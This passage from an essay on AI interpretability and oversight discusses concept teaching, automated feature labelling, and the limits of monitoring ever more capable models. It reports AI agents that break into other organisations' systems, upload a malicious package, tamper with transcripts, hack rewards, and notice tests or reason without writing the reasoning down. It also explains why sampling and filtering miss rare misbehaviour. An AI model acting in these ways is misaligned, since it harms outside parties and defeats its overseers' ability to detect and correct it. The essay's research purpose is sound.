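| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since these counts imply at least 0.32 if each concept is one observation. Even at 0.32, the gain would be more than two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not just luck.

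It is less certain that the players learned these particular concepts. The researchers mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They checked for a similar effect in the student network by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less than examples of the concept did. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have made the human result much more convincing, but there are few world champions to recruit.

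The filters also limit what we can conclude from the result about explanatory optimism. The concepts had already proved teachable to another neural network, so they were probably easier to learn than most. Novelty was judged against human games, but a grandmaster may understand an idea and choose not to play it.

One puzzle shows what a player could learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, this let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever because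 it provoked the pawn. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

The experiment measured only whether players could use the concept, because they scored a point for choosing AlphaZero's move whatever their reasons. The grandmaster's comment is some evidence of knowing why one move worked, but not of knowing why the puzzles belong together. The grandmaster apparently learned to use the concept even though Schut and colleagues, who discovered it, could not fully define it. They suggest that it involves improving one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but admit that this description may be incomplete and that what the examples have in common may not be clear.

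The scoring could also miss some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. It also describes a player who apparently failed to learn a concept that involved valuing space on the board more than captured pieces. Before the teaching, the player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle. Afterwards, in a new puzzle, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because one reply seemed to let Black stay ahead in material. The researchers thought the player might have needed more examples.

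### Features that seem inexplicable

People may also give up on a feature too early. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, describes a test of this on sparse autoencoder features that were hard to interpret. Its AI agents, like those of Han and colleagues, revised each explanation after experiments on new text. The final explanations predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than those from existing automated methods. One feature that had puzzled the researchers turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism, presumably passages that set out ideas in matching ways.

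This modestly supports explanatory optimism, because some features that looked inexplicable could be explained. However, people already had the concept of parallelism and the difficulty was in finding the right description, so the result doesn't show that they could learn an entirely new concept. The accuracy score again measures correct use, in this case whether someone or something can use an explanation to predict activations. It doesn't measure whether a person knows what the feature contributes to the model.

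Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent and found no improvement. On 27 features, its explanations averaged 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for a standard method that explains each feature once. On the five features whose activity was spread over the widest range of words, the agent scored 74.2% and the standard method 76.2%. Five features are too few to contradict *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, but the results suggest that repeated experiments don't always help.

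Human interpretability experts did worst, with 67.6%, even though they could run experiments too. This was partly because the model that scored the explanations had trouble with careful ones. An expert wrote that one feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% at picking out the sentences that activate the feature, while the cruder "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. For another feature, an expert worked out its function, which is to anticipate a word related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, while a description of the preceding text scored 85.5%.

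A low score is therefore poor evidence that a concept is beyond human understanding. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that many features have no clean explanation because the sparse autoencoder divided the model's activity badly. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than those in the striking examples people usually look at, and the weaker ones tend to be much noisier. If nobody can explain such a feature, the cause may be a flaw in the autoencoder rather than an alien concept in the model.

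### New words for machine concepts

Existing words can make different features look the same. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines labels that an expert wrote for 722 features of two small language models. The expert used only 235 different labels and called 101 features "plural nouns". Some of these features may be near duplicates, but nobody could tell which from the labels.

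In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. If researchers call something a "sentiment neuron", for instance, they may stop looking for ways it differs from what people mean by sentiment. A good new word, like "doomscrolling", would be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful in many situations.

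One objection is that people can already describe any concept with the words they have, if they use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that conversation would be very awkward if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. A short word also leaves more room in memory for other things, and people can combine it with words they know, as in "houseboat". But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. Giving each of the 101 features its own name would help only if someone could say how they differ.

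The researchers tried the idea on Google's Gemma. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They had Gemma rate several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-rated ones so that it would capture Gemma's own standard for a good answer. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The difference is small, partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4. They learned more by reading the answers. A "good" tiramisu recipe was effusive, while the request for a bad one produced a refusal, the kind of answer that Gemma often rated lowest.

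Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ran a larger test with seven behaviours, such as giving short answers, flattering the user and answering wrongly. They trained a word for each behaviour on 2,100 examples and measured how far it moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the examples:

share of gap closed = (result − usual behaviour) ÷ (examples − usual behaviour)

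The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The researchers also asked Gemma questions about what each word meant, had another model condense the replies into a description, and used the description in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap, so ordinary language could convey most of what these words did. Descriptions worked less well for some words. The word that made Gemma use "like" more often closed the whole gap, but its description closed only 32%.

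Gemma also generated synonyms, some of which made no sense to people. One was "lack", a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same request reduced the median length of answers by Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. A person can learn to use "lack" this way in a few seconds, but its ordinary meaning doesn't explain why it works.

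Most of the words in these tests stood for things that people already understand. The clearest exception was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request used the new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. Both studies measured how models responded to the words, not whether people came to understand the concepts. Anyone with access to this version of Gemma could use the word to get answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability, without being able to say what those answers have in common.

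## Whether analysis can keep up with a capable system

A correct explanation that people understand may still come too late, after the model has caused harm or its developers have replaced it with a new version. AI may also become very powerful before researchers have reliable ways to look inside it. A tool that helps with one of these problems may do little for the others.

### Reading a model while it works

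In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues needed an hour or two to work out broadly how Claude 3.5 Haiku had processed one short prompt, and longer to check their explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his company had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions. At two hours each, a million circuits would take one person 1,000 working years. AI agents also produce far more text than a short prompt contains. A single transcript can run to millions of tokens, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026).

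The faster methods mostly skip the tracing. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn one internal state into a few paragraphs, which somebody still has to read. The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used on the "John" neuron, is quicker because it only lists words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version. The original lens averages its estimates over many positions in many texts, and some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each, and learns how to weight them, which mostly means ignoring the bad ones. The result is still a single table of numbers per layer, so a computer can apply it quickly. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present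 this as an early result.

A probe is cheaper still. Goodfire wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by copying a solution from memory. The researchers used simple made-up examples of code to find a direction in the model's activations:

direction = average activations when cheating − average activations when not cheating

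A probe multiplies the activations at each token by a list of weights and adds up the results. For one layer of Kimi K2, that takes 7,168 multiplications per token, while the model's own neurons need more than 20 billion. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that AI monitors missed when reading the model's written reasoning, and that they also worked well on data they weren't trained on.

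These methods are fast enough to follow a model as it works, but they provide less information than a traced circuit does. A probe detects only what it was built to detect. For example, a probe for cheating won't show whether the model is leaking a customer's data.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the roughly 90-year-old question of whether smooth fluid motion can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports that the agents worked for 88 hours. That makes 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years. If 1,000 people reviewed the work as fast as the agents did it, they would need 22 forty-hour weeks.

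They would probably need much longer, because a model generates text faster than a person can read it. Suppose each agent produced 50 tokens a second, which is a guess. An hour of its output would be 180,000 tokens, or about 135,000 words. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take nine hours, so the 22 weeks would become nearly four years.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, so nobody had to read all this to trust the theorem. But Lean checks only the finished proof. It would not reveal that an agent had broken into somebody's computer while working on it, and most of the tasks companies give to agents have no similar way to check the result.

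The backlog grows whenever work arrives faster than people review it:

backlog = (arrival rate − review rate) × time

If those 10,000 agents kept running, they would produce 1.68 million hours of work a week. The 1,000 reviewers would get through 40,000 hours, or 2.4% of it, and the backlog would grow by 1.64 million hours a week. Keeping up would take 42,000 reviewers, or more if they read more slowly than the agents write.

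Matching the average rate would not be quite enough either, because work comes in bursts. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and reading times, the average number of items waiting or under review is

items = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the review rate. A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has nine items on average, and one who is busy 99% of the time has 99. An organisation that wants to catch a break-in within minutes therefore needs reviewers who are idle for much of the day, which managers tend to regard as waste.

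### What sampling, flagging and later investigation miss

Companies can reduce the load by reading a random sample, which works well for common behaviour. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks, under a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests. At a rate of 50%, ten random runs would include at least one case 99.9% of the time.

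Sampling does much worse with rare events. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the open internet during tests of their hacking skills and gained access to other organisations' systems. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. Reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance.

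Software can instead pick out suspicious transcripts for closer reading. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's first attempt at this, in which AI agents searched for transcripts where Claude might have had internet access. The agents missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

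Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. At five minutes per transcript, the same review would have taken one person 383 working years.

The result is reassuring about break-ins that leave a web address in the text, but it offers little reassurance about a model that quietly puts a flaw into the code it writes, because a scan for web addresses is not designed to flag that. Finding the four known incidents was also an easy test, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. If two stages of a filter each catch 90% of a new kind of misbehaviour independently, together they catch 81%, and the other 19% goes unnoticed unless it causes visible trouble.

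The remaining option is to wait until something goes wrong and then investigate it thoroughly. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fourth incident took place in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. In one of the other incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of software that programmers install from. An investigation can explain such an act, but other people may have installed the package by then.

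Careful investigation is also slow. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of 43 test runs. Eighty days later, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which covers those nine transcripts. The researchers presumably had other work too, but the agents in the Navier–Stokes run could have done 19 million hours of new work in those 80 days.

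Sometimes investigators can't examine the model. In July, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers either. They had to rely mostly on transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, and Goodfire notes that the agents had tried to tamper with the transcripts. A company can largely avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights of every model it runs. Investigators can then feed the transcript back into the model and recompute the activations.

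Speed would not have solved every problem in that case, because an investigator who had the weights might still not have known how to analyze them. Henry cites a warning from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

### Starting again with each new version

Anthropic's reports on incidents and research in 2026 mention Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. A team that had spent the year analysing the first of these would have finished with an account of an old model. How much that matters depends on how much of the account is still true of the next one. If the new version is about the same size, the team can keep up only if

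share that carries over ≥ 1 − (time between versions ÷ time for a full analysis)

By the earlier estimate, 1,000 people would need 5.9 years to analyze Kimi K2. If a new version came out every six months, about 92% of the analysis would have to carry over from one version to the next for them to keep up.

Separately trained networks learn some of the same parts. Induction heads appeared in every sufficiently deep transformer that Olah had seen, and his team correctly predicted many of the features of an image network before training it. An analyst who had studied one of Cammarata's smaller image networks would know to look for car neurons in a larger one, but would still have to work out which of them responds to taxis. These results don't measure how many labels from a large language model would still hold in its successor.

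Growth in model size also limits how much work can be saved by reusing descriptions of an earlier model. Even if every neuron in Kimi K2 had an exact counterpart in Kimi K3, 206 million of K3's neurons would be new, and describing them at five minutes each would take nearly 8,600 working years. Explanations of single outputs may also get longer. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest.

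Someone also has to match neurons in the old model to their counterparts in the new one. If the developers train the new model from scratch, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the old one has no special relation to the neuron with that number in the new one, so an analyst would have to run the same texts through both models and look for neurons that activate in the same places. Machines can do this, and an old label is easy to test on a new neuron by checking whether the neuron activates where the label implies it should. Connections are harder to carry over. A new model might have the same "known entity" and "can't answer" features as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but if one suppressed the other less strongly, the model might no longer invent the citation.

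The prospects are much better when the new version is the old model with some further training. Its neurons keep their places and many may hardly change, so researchers can run both versions on the same text and study only the difference:

change = activation in the new version − activation in the old version

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a verbalizer on such differences to recover a secret word. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method, Activation Oracles, in which researchers train language models to answer questions about their own activations. One test was whether these models could uncover misalignment that further training had introduced.

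These comparisons can miss problems. If the old version already had a fault, it won't show up as a difference. A comparison also covers only the texts that someone runs through both versions. The model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 might look the same as its predecessor on every prompt that gave the year as 2023. A small change can also give an old part a new role, so an analyst who finds the change may still need to know what the old part does.

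Methods carry over from one model to the next better than findings do. The natural language autoencoder, for example, has to be retrained for each model but not reinvented. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a more ambitious plan along these lines. Steinhardt's team at Transluce would train an AI system on a large collection of experiments on one particular model, then on oversight tasks with verified answers. People could then ask the system whether, for example, the model has an objective that its own answers would not reveal. A new model would need new experiments, but computers could run most of them. If the system's answers were trustworthy, analyzing the new model would take computing time instead of thousands of working years.

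### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei described interpretability as in a race with model intelligence. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious about his larger aim, a kind of brain scan that would reveal a wide range of faults even in very advanced AI, but he bet strongly that it would exist within 5–10 years. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts held, the brain scan would arrive three to nine years after the systems for which it was most needed.

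He was optimistic because, within the past year, researchers had learned to trace a model's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it. But he acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the company had found at most 3% of them.

By early December 2026, there was little sign that Anthropic would meet the 2027 goal. The 12–15% success rate of natural language autoencoders in its auditing game is far from reliable. When the company needed to know whether its models had broken into other people's systems, it searched their transcripts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, and that its researchers have helped investigate real incidents. Some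 of their tools have clearly become useful, which fits Amodei's view that the race is not all or nothing.

### How fast the models are improving

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for tasks that mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

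A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. At that rate, it would go from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 22 months. Amodei's brain scan would then still be at least a year away.

The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and at that pace an error of 2.3 times would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months. The people who tried the harder tasks may have been more skilled. The data could not settle whether they were, and this bias could affect the doubling time as well.

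A tenfold increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular. This gives some support to extrapolating from today's horizons, though few tasks are long enough to test it.

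AI is also speeding up the research that produces better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this speedup. According to Mowshowitz's summary of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

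If AI speeds up interpretability and the rest of AI research equally, the order in which they reach their goals does not change. Suppose that without the speedup, interpretability needs eight more years and dangerously powerful AI is four years away. Doubling both speeds cuts these times to four years and two, so dangerously powerful AI still arrives first. With the rest of AI research at double speed, interpretability would have to go four times as fast as before to finish at the same time.

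### Reasoning that models don't write down

Until recently, people could learn a lot about what a model was doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This doesn't require interpreting the network's internals, and a cheaper AI system can do most of the reading. But it works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

Newer models seem to reveal less of their reasoning in writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is less informative to monitors than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The first finding shows what a model can do and does not prove that it hides anything in ordinary use. But developers who rely on written reasoning have less protection if the model can reason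 without writing.

Natural language autoencoders have already detected some thoughts that models did not write down. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they showed signs that the model knew it was being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*. On seven of the evaluations, the model never mentioned this in writing. The same method gave a rate of 4% in ordinary use, so the results closest to 5% could be noise.

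Interpretability has been an extra check on models that people could also monitor by reading their written reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, interpretability researchers will have to take over the monitoring that readers now do, on larger models and with methods whose explanations still contain many invented details.

### Agents as researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability research will ever catch up at its current pace, because each generation of models is usually much more complex than the last. They guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. They also guess that, as of early 2025, it had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable.

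The pessimists' estimate is closer to Amodei's than it looks. If progress in interpretability doubled every year, going from 1/50th of the distance to the whole would take between five and six years, and going from 1/5,000th would take about twelve. Amodei expected 5–10 years. The pessimists could accept his schedule and still expect disaster, because they don't think the world has that long. If the field instead covered a constant one-fiftieth of the distance each year, it would need another 49 years even on their most generous guess.

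Cammarata is far more hopeful about the field than he used to be, because he thinks researchers can now run experiments on a network's own neurons "at agentic scale". The capability that makes models hard to keep up with would then also let them speed up the analysis. The estimate of 5,900 working years for Kimi K2 comes to 11.8 million hours. Ten thousand agents running day and night, each working no faster than a person, would finish in seven weeks. Kimi K3 would take them less than nine months.

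Whether this works depends on how much of interpretability consists of tasks with checkable answers. Testing a neuron's label is one such task, because an agent can write new text, predict whether the neuron will fire, and find out immediately. Agents are improving fastest at work like this because their developers can train them on it. Deciding which behaviours to worry about, or whether an explanation is deep enough, is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff found none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is quite similar to designing an audit. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

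So agents may soon fill in an atlas of neurons, while people still have to decide which questions to answer with it. There would also be a backlog again, because 10,000 agents working for seven weeks would produce far more research than people could read. Checking a random sample would probably miss rare but dangerous mistakes, and the agents might be copies of the model they are studying.

### What slower development would change

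Amodei argued in 2025 that a lead of even one or two years could decide whether a working "brain scan" for AI models exists in time. He wanted the United States and its allies to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so that they could use part of their lead to work on interpretability before going further. He expected that if both sides reached powerful AI at the same time, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible. His argument depends on the export controls working and on the leading companies using the time for that work, even though they also compete with one another.

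A two-year pause in capability growth could help researchers a great deal. At the current rate measured by METR, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold in that time. During a pause, researchers could improve their tools on models they already had instead of starting again on much more capable ones. If new versions came every two years instead of every six months, the share of the Kimi K2 analysis that has to carry over would fall from 92% to 66%. People would also have time to train and to repeat experiments that they now do once. A pause would not help much if companies cut their spending on interpretability or if researchers lost access to the strongest models. It would also delay better AI analysts, although existing ones can already do a great deal of the checkable work.

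Slower development would barely reduce the backlog, because 10,000 copies of an existing model produce the same amount of work whether or not a better model is coming. To reduce it, companies would have to run fewer agents or delay their riskiest actions until someone had checked them. Reading everything the 10,000 agents did would take 42,000 people. If each agent instead asked permission once a day, before an action such as publishing a software package, and each check took five minutes, about 146 people working ordinary weeks could handle the requests.

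## How much of a model must be understood

How much of a model researchers must understand depends on what they want to claim. Researchers needed about 100 neurons to control how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. To certify that the same model is safe, they might have to read all of its neurons, and even that might not be enough. Olah described the most demanding claim in his 2023 talk. He thought people most want AI safety to let them say that in every situation a model could be in, it "will never deliberately do X", where X might be deceiving its users. He admitted that this was a wild goal and that nobody was anywhere near it.

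His best guess at a method was for researchers to list all of a model's features, check what each one does in its circuits, and show that none of them helps the model to deceive. This assumes that a model can deceive people deliberately only by using certain features. Researchers would not have to test every input, because a model that lacks the parts for a computation can't carry it out on any input.

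The argument that a model is safe fails if the list of features is incomplete, since the missing feature may be the one that matters. Proving that a model is dangerous is much easier in this respect, because a single deceptive circuit is enough to show that it can deceive. It is also hard to know when a list of features is complete, because larger sparse autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones left out, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Someone who reads neurons at least knows how many there are. If Cammarata is right that neurons are the network's real building blocks, Olah's main worry in 2023, superposition, mostly goes away, but his lesser worry, the size of the network, remains.

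The word "deliberately" narrows the claim. The citation that Claude 3.5 Haiku invented would not refute it, because no part of that circuit was there to deceive anyone. A model could therefore pass Olah's test and still do harm because of how its ordinary parts are combined.

Showing that a model has forgotten something is harder than showing that it has learned it, because a researcher has to rule out a surviving copy anywhere in the network rather than find a single one. A company that wants to publish a model with no knowledge of biological weapons would need to do this. Researchers have already had trouble replacing a single fact. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda described a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model even gave train directions to Rome. However,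 the edit had apparently added a much stronger association with Rome without replacing the old fact. When someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered "Rome".

### The chance of missing a mechanism

Wiblin suggested in the same interview that even if people understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%. Some simple arithmetic helps to show how serious this is. Suppose people have read a share p of a model's components, chosen at random, and a harmful mechanism uses k components. Then

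chance that all k went unread = (1 − p)^k

If people have read a random 90% of a model's components, the chance that they have missed every component of a mechanism is 10% if it has one component, 1% if it has two, and one in ten billion if it has ten. Reading 90% of the model would then be plenty to find part of a mechanism, unless the mechanism was tiny. The mechanisms that researchers have traced often have far more than ten components. For instance, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that substantially influenced a model's answer to a question about Dallas.

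But reading a component is not the same as recognising its part in a mechanism. Someone who labels a neuron "dates and calendars" has read it, and may have no idea that it also helps the model decide when to write insecure code. Let r be the chance that a person who reads a component realises that it belongs to the harmful mechanism. Then

chance that nobody recognises any of the k = (1 − p × r)^k

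The table uses p = 0.9 and assumes that readers recognise one component in ten, so r = 0.1.

| Components in the mechanism | Chance that all went unread | Chance that people read every one | Chance that nobody recognises any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 2 | 1% | 81% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 59% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 35% | 39% |

For the mechanism with ten components, reading the rest of the model would lower the chance of recognising nothing from 39% to only 35%. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 instead would lower it to about 0.25%. People who have already read most of a model would therefore usually gain more from studying how its parts work together than from reading the rest.

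The last column is probably still too optimistic, because it assumes that each component gives the reader an independent chance to notice a problem. If a mechanism consists of ordinary parts, as the one behind the invented citation did, all of its labels will look harmless, and a reader who sees nothing wrong with one will probably see nothing wrong with the others.

Olah's claim also covers every harmful mechanism in the model. Wiblin pointed out that a model might have many different ways to deceive people. If it had 100 separate mechanisms of two components each, and each mechanism had a 1% chance of being left completely unread, the chance that people left at least one completely unread would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Finding the others would be extremely useful, but it would not justify the word "never".

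### Components that are rarely active

The formulas also assume that people read components at random. In practice they usually start by collecting text that activates a component, so they are most likely to miss the ones that seldom activate. If a component is active on a fraction f of tokens, then

chance that it stays silent for N tokens = (1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

Olah illustrated how rare features can be with his own name, which he guessed might come up once in 100 million tokens, or once in a billion. Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens, in which a feature for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have a 90% chance of never activating. The 10 billion tokens that Tigges and colleagues used would activate it about 100 times. But even a larger collection of ordinary text may not contain a secret phrase that triggers planted misbehaviour, and it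 can't contain situations that don't exist yet. According to testingthewaters, people began studying circuits in language models partly because new capabilities, some of them harmful, kept being discovered years after training.

A neuron that never activates would look odd, and an analyst could examine its weights. An exception inside a familiar component is easier to overlook. For example, sparse autoencoders sometimes produce features like "starts with E but isn't the word elephant". Someone who labelled this feature "starts with E" would be right about nearly every word and would count the feature as explained.

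A description of a model can leave out many of its features and still score well on average. Bushnaq warned in 2024 that a sparse autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, and still raise the model's loss by only a small fraction of a unit, because most features matter on very few tokens. If leaving out a feature adds 10 to the loss, an enormous error, on one token in 100 million, the average loss rises by only 0.0000001. A description that accounts for 99.9% of a model's performance may therefore omit the components that become active in an emergency.

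### Full understanding as a research goal

Some researchers still want to understand whole networks. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues for this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, often reveals several mistaken assumptions at once. Seeing a model's internal state would be especially valuable if the model might be scheming, meaning that it behaves well in order to pursue a hidden aim, because an honest model and a scheming one can look the same from outside.

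Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Gao expects many current safety methods to break eventually, much as software fixed by changing settings until it worked can fail at any time. Someone who knows why a method works has a better idea of which changes would break it, and might get a warning before it fails.

A commenter on the essay added that if developers keep changing a model until some warning sign disappears, they may end up with a model that hides the sign instead of one that is safe. The commenter argued that with a deeper understanding, developers could correct the cause of the problem and would have a better chance of noticing if the model had started to hide it.

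Gao thinks that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. One test replaces a model's activations with the ones that people's explanations predict, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the model's behaviour changes, the explanation has left something out. Gao wrote in December 2025 that every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers had to use weaker ones. The 73% that Tigges and colleagues later reported comes from a weaker test, since it covers individual neurons only where they fire strongly.

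He also sees rapid progress on small circuits. In 2022 researchers explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and did not include the MLP neurons. In OpenAI's models with few connections, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

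Part of this improvement comes from choosing a model that is easier to explain. Gao acknowledges that his team trained its models from scratch to be readable, though he thinks the techniques could be extended to existing ones. He also reports that randomly chosen neurons in these models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. A few readable circuits are therefore weak evidence of how readable the rest of the network is.

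Gao's next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. GPT-1 has 36,864 MLP neurons, and Kimi K2 has 1,280 times as many. Gao hopes that studying an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. He concedes that fully understanding networks might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

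Another commenter doubted that the goal makes sense. A person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Being able to answer any specific question about it, given time, might be enough, but a perfect answer would require an argument that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, so the person would still have to account for all the detail. That leaves only strong evidence without proof, and a programme that settles for this begins to resemble the alternative to the ambitious one. Even strong evidence is hard to get, because when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may take over its work.

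A mathematician asked in the same discussion whether each small region of possible inputs might have its own explanation, with no single explanation for all of them. Rai and colleagues' circuits, which worked for the first object in a list but failed for the eighth, suggest this is realistic. Separate explanations could still support Olah's claim, but only if somebody could show that together they cover every input.

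### Results that need only partial understanding

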